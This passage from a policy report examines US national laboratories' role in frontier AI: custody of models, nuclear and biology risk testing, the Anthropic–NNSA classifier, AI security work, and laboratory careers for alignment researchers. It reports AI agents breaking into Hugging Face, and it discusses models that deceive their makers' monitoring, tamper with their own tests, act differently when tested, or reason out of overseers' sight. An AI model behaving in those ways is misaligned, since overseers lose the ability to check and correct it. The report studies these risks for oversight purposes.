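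Loss of trust in a developer is harder to address at the company's own site. If officials suspected that the developer had hidden a dangerous test result, or that its model had learned to deceive the company's monitoring, inspectors there would still depend on the company's engineers to explain the system and on its records to show what had happened. Officials might then want a copy of the model on a network that neither the company nor the model had helped to set up.

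The incidents of 2026 have not gone that far. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House began working with the companies on secret safety measures after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The accord followed, and then the Force. Each response assumed that the developers would repair their own systems. According to the R Street Institute, calls for nationalisation revived after Anthropic judged Mythos too powerful for immediate public release. The administration has not taken up those calls beyond talks about shares and profits.

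A forced move would also be difficult when officials most wanted it. Copying weights takes hours or days, but a developer that has lost the government's trust may refuse to cooperate, go to court or lose the staff who understand the model. The government would also need a secure place to put the model, and if the high-security centres in NSPM-11 did not exist by then, officials might have to leave it where it was and take control of the building.

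Even a successful move would not necessarily bring a model to DOE. A model that could design a nuclear device would probably go to a weapons laboratory, because its outputs might be Restricted Data. A model that could break into networks might go to NSA. No federal body is the obvious host for a model that deceived its makers.

### How the host changes with the degree of work

| Degree of state frontier AI work | Likeliest host | Best case for a laboratory |
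|---|---|---|
| Use | Every agency, mostly on developers' or cloud companies' machines | Scientific research |
| Testing | NSA for hacking, NIST and outside auditors for broader checks | Nuclear risks |
| Adaptation to classified data | Whichever agency owns the data | Restricted Data |
| Custody | No clear favourite among the Pentagon, NSA and the weapons laboratories | A model with dangerous nuclear knowledge |
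| Training | Developers' own sites | A very large public investment in computing |
| National project | Developers' sites under federal supervision, at least at first | DOE as overseer |

Testing of AI models is likely to stay divided among agencies unless Congress passes a bill like S. 2938, which would give all of it to DOE. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NSA now has the classified work on hacking. The laboratories' strongest claim is to testing models for nuclear risks.

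Agencies adapt models where their data is held. The Pentagon has little reason to send its battle plans to Livermore to retrain a model, and NNSA has even less reason to send warhead designs to NSA. The exchanges required by NSPM-11 may let agencies share adapted models later, but a model trained on weapons data would still be restricted to people cleared to see that data.

The laboratories and the other candidates are most evenly matched on custody. Custody requires a secure building, cleared staff and enough chips to run a finished model, and Los Alamos already has all three on a small scale. The Pentagon and the NSA can make similar claims, and the Pentagon could pay for a larger site. The choice may depend on which body first builds one of the new high-security centres.

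Developers would lose their advantage in training only if they failed or refused to cooperate, or if Congress decided to spend tens of billions of dollars. Because of that advantage, a national project would probably start at their sites, with federal officials and guards moving in. The new secure data centre that Harris and Harris propose could follow if the project lasted long enough to build it. DOE or the Pentagon could oversee either stage, but the Pentagon has a head start because of the officials Trump has chosen to lead on AI.

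## What AI safety and alignment research do the laboratories already do?

The laboratories' best-documented AI safety work is testing models for dangerous knowledge, especially about nuclear weapons. Several laboratories also study how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems. Their alignment research is much less visible, and no laboratory is publicly known for it the way Anthropic is.

Skill in one of these areas may not carry over to another. A weapons physicist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. A security researcher assumes that a hostile person is trying to manipulate the model. An alignment researcher treats the model itself as a possible adversary, which might hide what it can do from the people testing it.

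### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

NNSA and Anthropic began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Anthropic could not do this alone because the criteria for a dangerous answer are secret. A company without access to weapons data cannot tell whether its model's output contains a real design principle or nonsense, and an NNSA physicist who explained the difference might disclose Restricted Data.

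Anthropic put Claude in a Top Secret environment where NNSA staff with clearances could question it freely, the company's Marina Favaro told WIRED, as reported in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. NNSA has since tested later versions in its own secure cloud and sent Anthropic feedback. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA official Wendin Smith described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

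Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much Claude could help a bomb-maker. The public product of the tests is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. After a year of testing, NNSA listed signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than topics such as reactors or nuclear medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read.

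Anthropic also had private data to protect. It did not want to give users' conversations to a weapons agency, so it built the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

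Anthropic reported that in the published test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful ones produced an overall error of 3.8%. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

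Eighty is too few to show that false alarms are rare. When a test produces no errors, a standard rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of error-free trials

With 80 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because harmless conversations about nuclear topics far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose Claude's users held 100,000 harmless conversations and 20 dangerous ones. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 of the harmless conversations and 19 of the dangerous ones, so reviewers would read more than 50 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

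The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately alarming prompts. That is encouraging, but the testers did not know the classifier was running, so they were not trying to evade it as a careful proliferator would.

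What happened to the joint testing is less clear, because no clear public record shows how DOE's 2026 review of Anthropic technology ended. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would need people who know the secrets to update the list of warning signs as models improve. Anthropic also said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA.

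### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

Written tests can show what a model knows about biology, but many people who can describe an experiment cannot perform it. OpenAI gave this as its reason for working with Los Alamos. Its example was mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by weight, which is easy to describe but hard to carry out on a real sample.

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced plans to measure how much GPT-4o, a model that could see and speak, helped experts. The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), instead tested ChatGPT o1 with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

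In the three-day task, participants had to insert a piece of DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, grow the bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. The researchers chose this task as a safe stand-in for work that a malicious person might attempt. Participants who failed could try again, and specialists gave limited help to those who got stuck.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
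|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with ChatGPT did better on each measure, but by only one or two people. If the model made no difference and four of the ten participants were going to succeed at the first attempt, chance would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore call the results "consistent with" an improvement in skill and do not claim to have shown one. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful in its summary, where it presents the findings as showing ways that AI can raise beginners' skills.

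The observations are more useful than the success rates. In early trials, the version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-only o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could make misuse harder by having models refuse to give step-by-step instructions for common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also hinder students and legitimate researchers.

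The task was also too easy. If most people can finish it without AI, the experiment has little chance of detecting any benefit from AI. The researchers recommend adding obstacles, such as missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, and measuring the number and type of mistakes at each step. They think a study of a very persistent attacker, with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, might need at least 100 people in the AI group.

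The paper appeared in December 2025, a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1, and the company had replaced the model by then. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run such a study for every new model. They propose running one or a few large experiments to find where people benefit from AI, then using quick automated tests to check later models on those points.

The laboratories also have more competition in biology than in nuclear physics. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a public account of their safety tests, Anthropic reports that it ran most tests itself and used outside firms and specialists for others. In one of the biology and chemistry tests, teams of biologists designed a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Work like that does not require a DOE laboratory. Private firms cannot easily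 offer similar testing for nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts who may hold the relevant information.

### The interagency taskforce

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate tests of this kind across the government. Its founding members included ten DOE laboratories, the Pentagon, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to MeriTalk, the group was to cover nuclear, chemical and biological dangers as well as hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

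Pacific Northwest was one of the ten. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist there who works on AI, told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce gave safety experts a chance to evaluate models "before they are deployed". Early access is valuable to a laboratory, which would otherwise have to negotiate it with each developer separately.

TRAINS continued after the change of administration. The AI Safety Institute, which chaired it, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That count does not show how many models the laboratories have tested or whether a result has ever delayed a release.

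More is public about CAISI's own testing. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in mid-2026, after the government had lifted its export controls, Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own account of a favourable result, and it concerns hacking rather than nuclear weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, and only a law such as S. 2938 would require them to.

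In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu favours federally funded research centres as outside assessors, partly because their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The DOE laboratories are in the same legal category, but OpenAI supplied the models for the Los Alamos biology study, and developers have pledged computing credits to the Genesis Mission. This support need not bias a test, and a laboratory could make its findings more credible by keeping its testers apart from the scientists who use the developers' products.

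### Securing AI systems against attack

Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as early partners. Its staff study threats to the AI used in cybersecurity, satellite imagery, nuclear non-proliferation, and face recognition and similar identity checks. Most of these systems are much narrower than a frontier model.

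An Oak Ridge study that predates the center illustrates its approach. Robert Bridges and colleagues tested four commercial programs for detecting malicious software, including some that use machine learning and one that looks for the signatures of known malware. They gave the programs 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. The programs almost never raised a false alarm, but they missed 37% of the malicious files, including every "polyglot", a file built to be valid in two formats at once so that a scanner may read it as the harmless one.

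In 2025 Zikui Cai and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Livermore, built a defence for large language models that divides the job of answering a user among several AI agents. One decides whether a request looks dangerous, others refuse it or answer it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. With only 20 training examples, the system withheld nearly all the hazardous knowledge tested by a standard set of questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 7.9% of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 55% for similar methods.

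That defence could protect an online service, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a thief who copied them would get the dangerous knowledge without the agents guarding it. A laboratory holding a frontier model could use the defence alongside physical security, but not in place of it.

Sandia and Pacific Northwest have studied attacks on older kinds of AI. In the 2010s, a Sandia team under Philip Kegelmeyer studied attacks that change the labels on training data, for instance by marking malicious files as safe, and developed ways to detect the tampering and limit the damage. At Pacific Northwest, Winston Wu and colleagues altered letters, words and sentences to mislead programs that answer questions about a text, and found that combining several programs improved the results. Frontier models learn from far more data and accept far more varied requests, so neither study shows how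 well such defences would work on them.

The laboratories also bring in outside help with AI security. The Idaho laboratory leads Prometheus, a three-year, $60 million Genesis Mission project on nuclear energy that includes Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, announced in August that it would contribute its AI security expertise to the project. Oak Ridge and Sandia have their own specialists, but a research group that studies attacks may not be set up to protect a working system every day.

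### Alignment research proper

Some researchers at Pacific Northwest work on interpretability, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. In 2023 Davis Brown and colleagues there compared the internal representations of different language models (the patterns of numbers they compute as they process text). They found that this could reveal differences in how models handle unfamiliar material, even when the models scored alike on ordinary tests.

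This matters for alignment because a deceptive model might also pass every ordinary test. An examiner who could see a difference inside the model would not have to rely on its answers. The models in the study were small by current standards, and nobody had trained them to deceive. The tool might help researchers detect deception, but the study does not show that it can.

A 2025 paper by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, including two Livermore researchers, describes a kind of model that could be harder to oversee. They used Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to train a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that can repeat part of its internal calculation many times before producing each word. More repetitions improved its answers to reasoning problems. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words, and developers read those steps for signs that a model is planning something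 it should not. Developers have less to read when a model does more of its reasoning through internal calculation.

Geiping and colleagues studied how to make models reason better, which is not alignment research. But their paper shows that laboratory staff and machines can contribute to experiments on language model design, which alignment researchers also need. These two examples are not a survey, and any such work on classified networks would not appear in journals. Still, no laboratory has a publicly known programme on deception or oversight comparable to those at the leading developers.

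In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to repair the software that tested it. Anthropic did not think this had posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it recognised that a misaligned model could interfere with its own testing. As an outside institution, a national laboratory could run separate tests, with software the model had never touched and on a network it could not reach.

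To do this well, the laboratory would need unfinished versions of a model as well as the finished product. Anthropic examined versions of Opus 4.6 from several points in training, including some without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Such versions help researchers tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it and declines to use it. An ordinary licence like Livermore's doesn't include them. The laboratory would also need people who know how language models behave, because expertise in nuclear physics doesn't provide that knowledge.

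### Would the weapons laboratories' methods work on AI?

The clearest contribution the laboratories can make is classified knowledge of threats. In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of the people who might misuse Claude for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, partly because access to information was restricted. An examiner with a security clearance may know which steps real weapons programmes have failed at, and can focus on whether a model helps with those. That knowledge is of little use for judging whether a model is trying to deceive its designers.

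The weapons laboratories also have long experience judging the reliability of machines they cannot fully test. The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in 1992. Since then, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have assessed warheads using simulations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. Their directors report their conclusions to the government each year.

One method they use compares a safety margin with the uncertainty about it:

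confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

The margin is the gap between a component's expected performance and the minimum the weapon needs to work. If a part is expected to deliver 130 units of energy and the weapon needs at least 100, the margin is 30. If the combined errors in the simulations and measurements could amount to 10 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3, which is comfortable. A ratio near 1 means the errors could be about as large as the margin, so the part might not deliver enough energy.

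An evaluator could apply the same formula to an AI model. Suppose officials would accept dangerous answers to at most 5% of a set of harmful prompts, and tests put a model's rate at 2%, with an uncertainty of one percentage point. The margin is three points and the ratio is again 3. But that result holds only for prompts like those in the test. This limit matters more for a model than for a warhead, because people attacking a model search for prompts that the testers missed.

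The comparison is weaker still for alignment. Engineers can specify the minimum energy a warhead component needs, but researchers have no agreed measure of deception in a model and no threshold for how much is acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Weapons physicists can check their simulations against well-established physics and more than a thousand past explosions, whereas no comparable theory predicts how a language model will behave in a new situation.

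Very rare failures are also hard to test for. An evaluator who wanted to show that a model causes a disaster less than once in a million uses would need about three million trials without one, by the rule used above for the nuclear classifier, and the trials would have to resemble real use. A new version of the model might require new trials. Developers replace their models every few months, which leaves much less time to build up evidence than the decades available for slow-changing warhead designs.

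The techniques apply better to the laboratories' own scientific models. A surrogate for a fusion simulation has a measurable error, and researchers can check the surrogate's estimate of that error by running the full simulation. They can also restrict the surrogate to conditions like those in its training data, which nobody can do with a general-purpose chatbot.

The weapons laboratories' practice of reviewing each other's work may be more useful for frontier models than their mathematics. Los Alamos and Livermore designed different warheads, and each has experts with the knowledge, and some professional incentive, to find the other's mistakes. Two laboratories could similarly run separate tests on the same AI model and withhold their results from each other until both had finished. If one found signs of deception that the other had missed, officials would learn about weaknesses in the tests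 as well as about the model.

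## How can an alignment researcher come to work at a laboratory?

The most realistic route is an ordinary postdoctoral or staff job in machine learning or AI security. The laboratories advertise jobs in AI safety, security and evaluation, but none of the recent advertisements described below is explicitly for alignment research. An applicant has to find a group whose project can include it, or win one of the few fellowships that let researchers choose their own topic.

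The contractors that run the laboratories do their own hiring, so there is no common application. Each laboratory recruits through its own website and sets its own pay. Scientists have considerable influence over whom their groups take on. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Opportunities* (2026), a newsletter for students and new graduates, advises even internship applicants to write to possible mentors first, because having one "is what gets you across the line".

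### What recent advertisements ask for

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has come closest to advertising alignment work. In 2024 it advertised a job titled *Machine Learning (AI Safety & Security)*. The 2026 version, titled *Machine Learning*, still lists "AI Safety & Security" first among the projects a postdoctoral researcher would support, followed by foundation models for materials science or biology and methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's answers are. The 2025 version gave the pay as $138,480 a year.

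The researcher would also develop methods to improve the "safety and trustworthiness" of the models. At a science laboratory, that could mean making a chemistry model flag uncertain predictions, which is useful but very different from checking whether a language model deceives its users. An applicant can only find out which kind of work the job involves by asking the group.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted someone to build testing systems for its Center for AI Security Research. *AI Security Systems Architect* (2026), the job posting, describes exercises in which one team attacks an AI system and another defends it, and "AI-on-AI" evaluations, in which one AI system tests another. The laboratory asked for experience designing large computer systems, a doctorate and two more years of work. Many alignment researchers build similar test systems, though they usually worry about the model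 rather than an outside attacker. The laboratory listed two such openings at the end of July 2026, but the page for this one, dated 3 September, marks it as closed.

A third post, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Senior AI Architect (Hybrid Eligible)*, is mainly engineering. The architect decides how the laboratory should run language models on its supercomputers and restricted networks and on approved cloud services. The post would suit someone interested in how an institution keeps control of models it did not make, but leaves little time for research.

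Subcontractors also advertise jobs. In 2025, Cadre5 advertised for an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Engineer*, a permanent job at a research institution in Oak Ridge. The engineer would write policies for the secure use of AI, check that staff follow the rules and set guidelines for datasets and models.

### Internships and graduate fellowships

Undergraduates and recent graduates can apply for Science Undergraduate Laboratory Internships (SULI), in which they work on a research project for 10 weeks in summer or 16 weeks in a semester. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Science Undergraduate Laboratory Internship* lists pay of $650 a week, plus $190 a week for housing. Columbia University's *Science Undergraduate Laboratory Internships* lists AI and the Genesis Mission among the fields for spring 2027, and states that applicants must be US citizens or permanent residents.

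A student waiting for a green card must have it by the application deadline, not just by the start of the internship, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Graduates stay eligible for two years after a first degree, even if they have since started a doctorate. Applicants need a grade average of at least 3.0. They name two laboratories, and the second sees the application only if the first does not select them. About a third of applicants get a place nationally, compared with about a quarter at Oak Ridge.

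Students who are neither citizens nor permanent residents have fewer options. One is the Livermore Lab Foundation's undergraduate fellowship, which is open to anyone who lives in the United States during the fellowship and can legally work there (*LLF Fellowship Application FAQs*, 2025).

The Computational Science Graduate Fellowship pays doctoral students $45,000 a year plus tuition for up to four years, and fellows spend three months at a DOE laboratory or site, according to the Krell Institute's *Department of Energy Computational Science Graduate Fellowship Seeks Applicants for 36th Class*. The last deadline was 15 January 2026. Applicants must be citizens or permanent residents. NC State University's *Computational Science Graduate Fellowship* (2026) describes the intended applicants as final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students, so someone already finishing a doctorate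 is too late to apply.

An alignment student would also need a project that involves high-performance computing, such as studying the internal workings of a large scientific model. Fellowship places are scarce, with 29 in the class announced in June (Department of Energy, 2026), compared with 40 in 2024. About 30% of former fellows have worked at a DOE laboratory at some point, according to the Department of Energy's *Computational Science Graduate Fellowship (CSGF)*, so the fellowship does not commit anyone to a laboratory career.

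Doctoral students further along can use the Office of Science Graduate Student Research programme (SCGSR). It lets a student do part of a thesis at a laboratory for 3 to 12 months, and pays up to $3,600 a month plus up to $2,000 for travel, according to the University of South Carolina. It too is only open to citizens and permanent residents. The programme has two calls a year. The Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Science is now Accepting Applications for Graduate Student Research* (2026) announced the second call of 2026, which listed AI among the fields and closed on 4 November. Successful applicants start between June and October 2027.

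To apply, a student needs a laboratory scientist as a collaborator, a research proposal, proof of doctoral candidacy and two letters of support, according to Fermilab. The topic must fit one of the Office of Science's research programmes. A thesis on detecting errors or hidden behaviour in AI agents that run experiments might qualify, but one on the politics of superintelligence would not.

Oak Ridge runs a similar scheme, Graduate Research at ORNL, which is its largest internship programme for graduate students. It has no fixed deadline. The student first finds a scientist willing to supervise the work, and the scientist then starts the application.

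The Genesis Mission order calls for more routes of this kind. Section 5(b), published in the Federal Register, directs the President's science adviser to coordinate competitive fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with placements at the laboratories and access to the mission's platform. The section sets no deadline, number of places or pay. It also limits the training to applying AI in the sciences, so AI safety research is not an obvious fit.

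DOE seems to have started by adding the Genesis Mission to its existing programmes. Oregon State University's *Graduate Student Research Awards* describes SCGSR's spring 2026 call as having "a special emphasis" on the mission. There is no clear public evidence of a separate fellowship under section 5(b), so it is too early to plan a career around one.

### Postdoctoral posts and named fellowships

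An ordinary postdoctoral researcher joins a group that already has money for a particular project. The appointment usually lasts two years, with a third possible. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Becoming a Postdoc*, the laboratory pays at least $97,000 and considers people within five years of finishing their doctorate. Candidates can apply for an advertised project, which the laboratory recommends, or submit a general application. Staff search the general applications when they have an opening.

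Named fellowships give a researcher much more choice of topic, and most pay better.

| Fellowship | Length | Yearly pay | Citizenship and clearance | How to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence (Livermore) | Up to 3 years | $151,956 | No clearance; citizens of four countries generally need a green card or US citizenship | Six-page proposal by 1 October |
| Truman (Sandia) | 3 years | $123,300, or $139,600 in California | US citizens able to get a clearance | Short idea by 1 October, then a full proposal if invited |
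| Oppenheimer or Feynman (Los Alamos) | 3 years | Not listed separately | Varies by post | Nomination by a staff scientist for review in December |
| Wigner (Oak Ridge) | 3 years, with a staff job likely afterwards | Not advertised | Not specified in the advertisement | 1,500-word research statement in January, May or September |

The Lawrence Fellowship has the best terms for someone who wants to publish openly. Fellows pursue their own research agenda and present it in journals and at conferences, according to the latest advertisement, which Wiedinmyer (2026) circulated as *Lawrence Fellowship Postdoctoral Researcher, LLNL*. Computer science is one of the listed fields. Applicants must explain why their work matters to Livermore. The selection committee comes from many disciplines, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Fellowship*, so a proposal on interpretability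 has to make sense to scientists in other fields, such as chemists.

An alignment researcher has a poor chance of winning a Lawrence Fellowship at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. About one applicant in a hundred succeeds, according to the laboratory's *Three Lawrence fellows selected for 2026 cohort*, and the three in that cohort work on fusion, sensing and earth system science. Applying is still worthwhile, since the application takes little more than a few weeks to write, but a researcher can't count on being selected.

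Sandia National Laboratories' Truman Fellowship provides up to $100,000 a year for equipment, travel and extra staff. Fellows choose their own topic, as long as it serves national security, and develop the full proposal with a Sandia researcher, whom the selection committee will help them find. Fellows need a security clearance, for which Sandia requires US citizenship. Research on whether AI agents can be trusted inside a secure network would clearly serve national security, although the fellows Sandia profiles work mostly on materials and quantum physics.

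At Los Alamos, the Oppenheimer Fellowship covers research that fits the laboratory's mission, while the Feynman Fellowship is for theory and computing and may suit an alignment researcher better. Candidates for either need a nomination and a sponsor among the technical staff, according to the laboratory's *Eligibility and Appointments*. They should contact possible sponsors months before the December review.

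The Wigner Fellowship is one of three that Oak Ridge National Laboratory awards through a single competition. The laboratory compares it to a tenure-track post because fellows join as staff and stay after three years if both sides want it. Oak Ridge's *Distinguished Staff Fellowship* accepts people who finished a doctorate within the past five years or expect to within six months, and lists the future of computing and national security among its research directions. It excludes the laboratory's current and recent postdoctoral researchers, so anyone who wants the fellowship would do better to apply before taking an ordinary postdoctoral post there.

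Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also has two computing fellowships, the Alvarez and the Hopper, which it advertised at $137,916 to $142,053 for the round that closed in October 2025. The laboratory does no classified work, which simplifies both publication and hiring from abroad.

### Staff posts and joint university appointments

Staff posts usually have no end date, but they depend on the laboratory continuing to find money for the work. In Oak Ridge's July list, the AI security post required a doctorate and two years' experience, a machine learning research post that allowed remote work required a doctorate and four years, and a computer scientist post required only a bachelor's degree. In most cases, the laboratory counts extra education towards experience. Candidates apply through its jobs site and can leave a profile there for future openings.

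The list doesn't include pay or citizenship conditions. Any such conditions would be in the individual advertisements, and they are worth checking first, because a clearance requirement can rule out an applicant however strong their research record.

A university researcher can instead hold a joint appointment, in which the university and the laboratory agree how to divide the person's time and salary. Joint appointments have no standard length, pay or deadline. They generally begin with a shared project, and the two employers then negotiate. Oak Ridge has close ties with eight universities, including Duke, Georgia Tech, Tennessee and Virginia Tech. According to ExecutiveGov, Livermore signed an agreement with Auburn University in Alabama on 6 November 2026 that provides for exchanges of staff and students, and the partners mention testing language models before the models are used in power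 grids and other essential systems.

Visiting posts are easier to arrange. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Visiting Scholars at ORNL* describes stays of 1 to 12 months, which the laboratory can extend. Visitors do not become employees. Eligibility and payment vary by project.

### Clearance and citizenship

Many foreign nationals work at the laboratories, and Oak Ridge's staff come from more than 60 countries. Office of Science laboratories such as Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge are usually the most open to them, although they review foreign nationals before giving them access, and review citizens of some countries more closely. Q and L clearances normally require US citizenship.

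The weapons laboratories also have open posts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Deep Learning for Earth System Modeling Evaluation* (2026) required neither citizenship nor a clearance, while Livermore's *Center for Global Security Research Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) listed a Q clearance as an anticipated requirement. Anyone who works at Livermore for more than 179 days in a year, even in an open post, must pass a federal background check. New employees take a drug test that covers marijuana, which is legal in California but not under federal law.

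The defence authorisation act for 2025 generally bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from certain non-public areas of weapons facilities unless they also have US citizenship or a green card. Livermore applies this rule to the Lawrence Fellowship. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university would therefore probably have to apply to the Office of Science laboratories instead.

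An unclassified job can still require a clearance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's job posting *Network Security Architect* (2024) was for "unclassified operations", but the laboratory would not consider green card holders because the job required a clearance. Work on securing AI systems may have similar conditions, since a person who protects a network usually has wide access to it.

An employer has to sponsor an application for a security clearance, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory starts the federal investigation only after it has selected the candidate. The process often takes many months. In the meantime, a new employee can do open research, publish it and use unclassified computers, but cannot see weapons data or the classified copies of commercial models. Cleared employees at Livermore are also subject to random drug tests.

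### Working with a laboratory from outside

For many alignment researchers, time on a laboratory's computer may be more useful than a job there. DOE's INCITE programme allocates most of the time on Oak Ridge's Frontier and Argonne's Aurora. It accepts proposals each year from universities, companies and government bodies anywhere in the world. The smaller ALCC programme makes one-year awards for work that DOE considers a priority. Both programmes provide free computer time for open research but don't pay salaries. Access to the machines still involves a security review.

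Applicants must show that they need a very large computer and can use it efficiently. Interpretability work on a small model would not qualify. A project might qualify if it trained many versions of a model, planted a hidden behaviour in some of them, and tested whether an examiner could find it. Researchers without experience on these machines can usually ask the computing centre for a small trial allocation first. Outside academics can train language models on Frontier, as Geiping and colleagues did.

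Joint projects can also bring funding. For the Genesis Mission's 2026 competition, the Department of Energy (DOE) offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month projects and $6 million to $15 million for three-year ones. Teams for the larger awards had to include a laboratory and a company, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. University researchers could join such a team without changing employer, for example to test an AI agent that another partner was building. The smaller awards carry some risk, because a nine-month project ends if DOE does not select it for the next phase, according to the department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). A company or university with its own money can also use a cooperative research and development agreement.

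Employees on an AI developer's government team can sometimes get closer to classified AI work than most laboratory staff. For example, OpenAI's cleared researchers advise the weapons laboratories. These employees know their company's model well and may be able to see how a laboratory uses it. The classified work generally requires US citizenship, and an employee will find it harder than an outsider to criticise the model in public.

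Temporary posts at DOE headquarters mostly involve policy and management. In November 2025 DOE listed former employees of DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo in its AI and technology office, but did not explain on the page how to apply or how long the posts lasted. Universities, some non-profits and the laboratories themselves can lend people to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years, extendable to four. The home institution and the agency agree on who pays the salary. Company employees are not eligible, so a researcher at an AI company would have to resign and take an ordinary federal appointment.

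### Hiring after the cuts of 2025

The laboratories lost fewer people in 2025 than the administration's first budget plans implied. Among AI-relevant institutions, the clearest cuts were to federal staff, who supervise the laboratories but do not work for them. In February DOE dismissed a few hundred recently hired NNSA employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. Many others left the department under a government-wide resignation offer. Losing them can delay approvals and contracts.

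The contractors also made some cuts. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, as it was then called, laid off 114 people in May 2025. Laboratories that depend on renewable energy funding were more exposed to cuts than the weapons laboratories.

In July 2026 Oak Ridge listed 26 postdoctoral openings and more than 40 other early-career posts. Many of these replace staff who leave, so the list does not show whether the laboratory was growing. Several of the postdoctoral posts were in AI, and one was on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it and is relevant to protecting model weights.

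AI is probably one of the more secure fields to work in at the laboratories, because the administration and DOE's leadership want more AI work. But Congress has refused much of the money requested for 2027. A group that expects to hire an AI researcher may not know its budget until late in the year, so an applicant with another offer should ask whether the group already has the money for the post.

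### A US citizen finishing a doctorate in interpretability

An American citizen who expects to finish a doctorate on the internal workings of language models in the summer of 2027 can no longer apply for the Lawrence and Truman fellowships, whose deadlines were in autumn 2026. They could still apply for Oak Ridge's fellowship, in January if the degree will be complete by July, or in May if not. The realistic first post, however, is a postdoctoral position like Livermore's in machine learning, which already includes AI safety and security.

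That post would give the student experienced colleagues, time on unclassified computers, and scientific models whose errors researchers can check against a simulation or experiment. Such models are good for testing whether an interpretability method finds what it is supposed to find. The post would probably not provide unfinished versions of a developer's model or access to El Capitan. A citizen could seek a clearance later if the group had classified work and would sponsor one.

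Before accepting a position at a laboratory, a student should ask how much of the week would go to AI safety and how much to building models for materials science or biology. A group leader who cannot name a current safety project probably has no money for one. The student should also ask what the group has published recently and how long the laboratory took to approve those papers, since the student will need publications to get the next job.

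The source of funding determines how much freedom the student has. If a sponsor is paying for a specific tool, the student will have to build that tool, while money from the laboratory's own research budget may allow more exploration. The student should also find out when the funding ends and whether the group plans to move the work onto a classified network, because results moved there may be useful to the government but cannot go in a paper or a job talk.

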